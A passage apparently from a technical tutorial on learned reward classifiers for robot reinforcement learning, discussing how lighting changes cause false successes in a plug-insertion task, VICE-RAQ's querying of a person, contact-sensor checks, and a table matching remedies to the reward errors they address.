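A person can judge the plug directly and label attempts correctly under new lighting. The simplest arrangement is one label per attempt, as in the real-robot experiments of *RARM*, where the operator recorded success or failure after every run.

The 2019 paper *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* presents VICE-RAQ, an extension of VICE that asks a person fewer questions. From time to time, the system selects the state with the highest classifier score since the last question and asks whether it is a success. If the person says yes, the state joins the success examples; otherwise, it remains available as a failure.

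Asking about the highest-scoring image makes sense because a robot is most likely to exploit high-scoring failures. A yes answer also provides a success example in the new light, which VICE lacks after a change of lamps. But when the light keeps changing, this choice can miss those examples. The made-up classifier scores a half-inserted plug in bright light above a fully inserted one in the dark, so if both occur between two questions, the system asks about the half-inserted plug. Asking separate questions about bright and dark images would solve this.

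The robot can also use a contact sensor to decide when to ask a person whether an attempt succeeded. In the example above, the image classifier and the contact check disagree in about 5 of every 100 attempts, with the classifier accepting the plug and the contact check rejecting it. If a person judged these attempts, the robot would keep all its correct rewards, and the share of rewards that are false would fall to 32%. The remaining false successes pass both checks, so the robot would never ask about them. To estimate how common they are, the operator would also have to check a random sample of the attempts that pass both checks.

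### Which remedy addresses which error

| Remedy | Error it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lamps and camera settings | scores that shift with the room light | the robot moves, or its hand casts a shadow |
| Successes and failures in every light | light that serves as a sign of success | new lights and seasons |
| Colour jitter | dependence on overall brightness or colour | moved shadows, tasks in which colour matters |
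| Relighting of labelled images | dependence on shadows and highlights | strong reflections, small details that the software removes |
| Consistency loss | different scores for one state in two lights | weather that changes the correct reward |
| RoHIL | a policy that fails in new light | wrong recorded rewards |
| Confidence gate | reward for poorly matched images | confident errors, light that lowers every match score |
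| VICE | false successes that the robot exploits | real successes in a new light |
| Test-time updating | features that do not fit a new scene | adaptation to changes that matter |
| Contact check | false successes in images | outcomes that feel alike to the sensor |
| Asking a person | wrong or missing labels in a new light | errors that the system never asks about |
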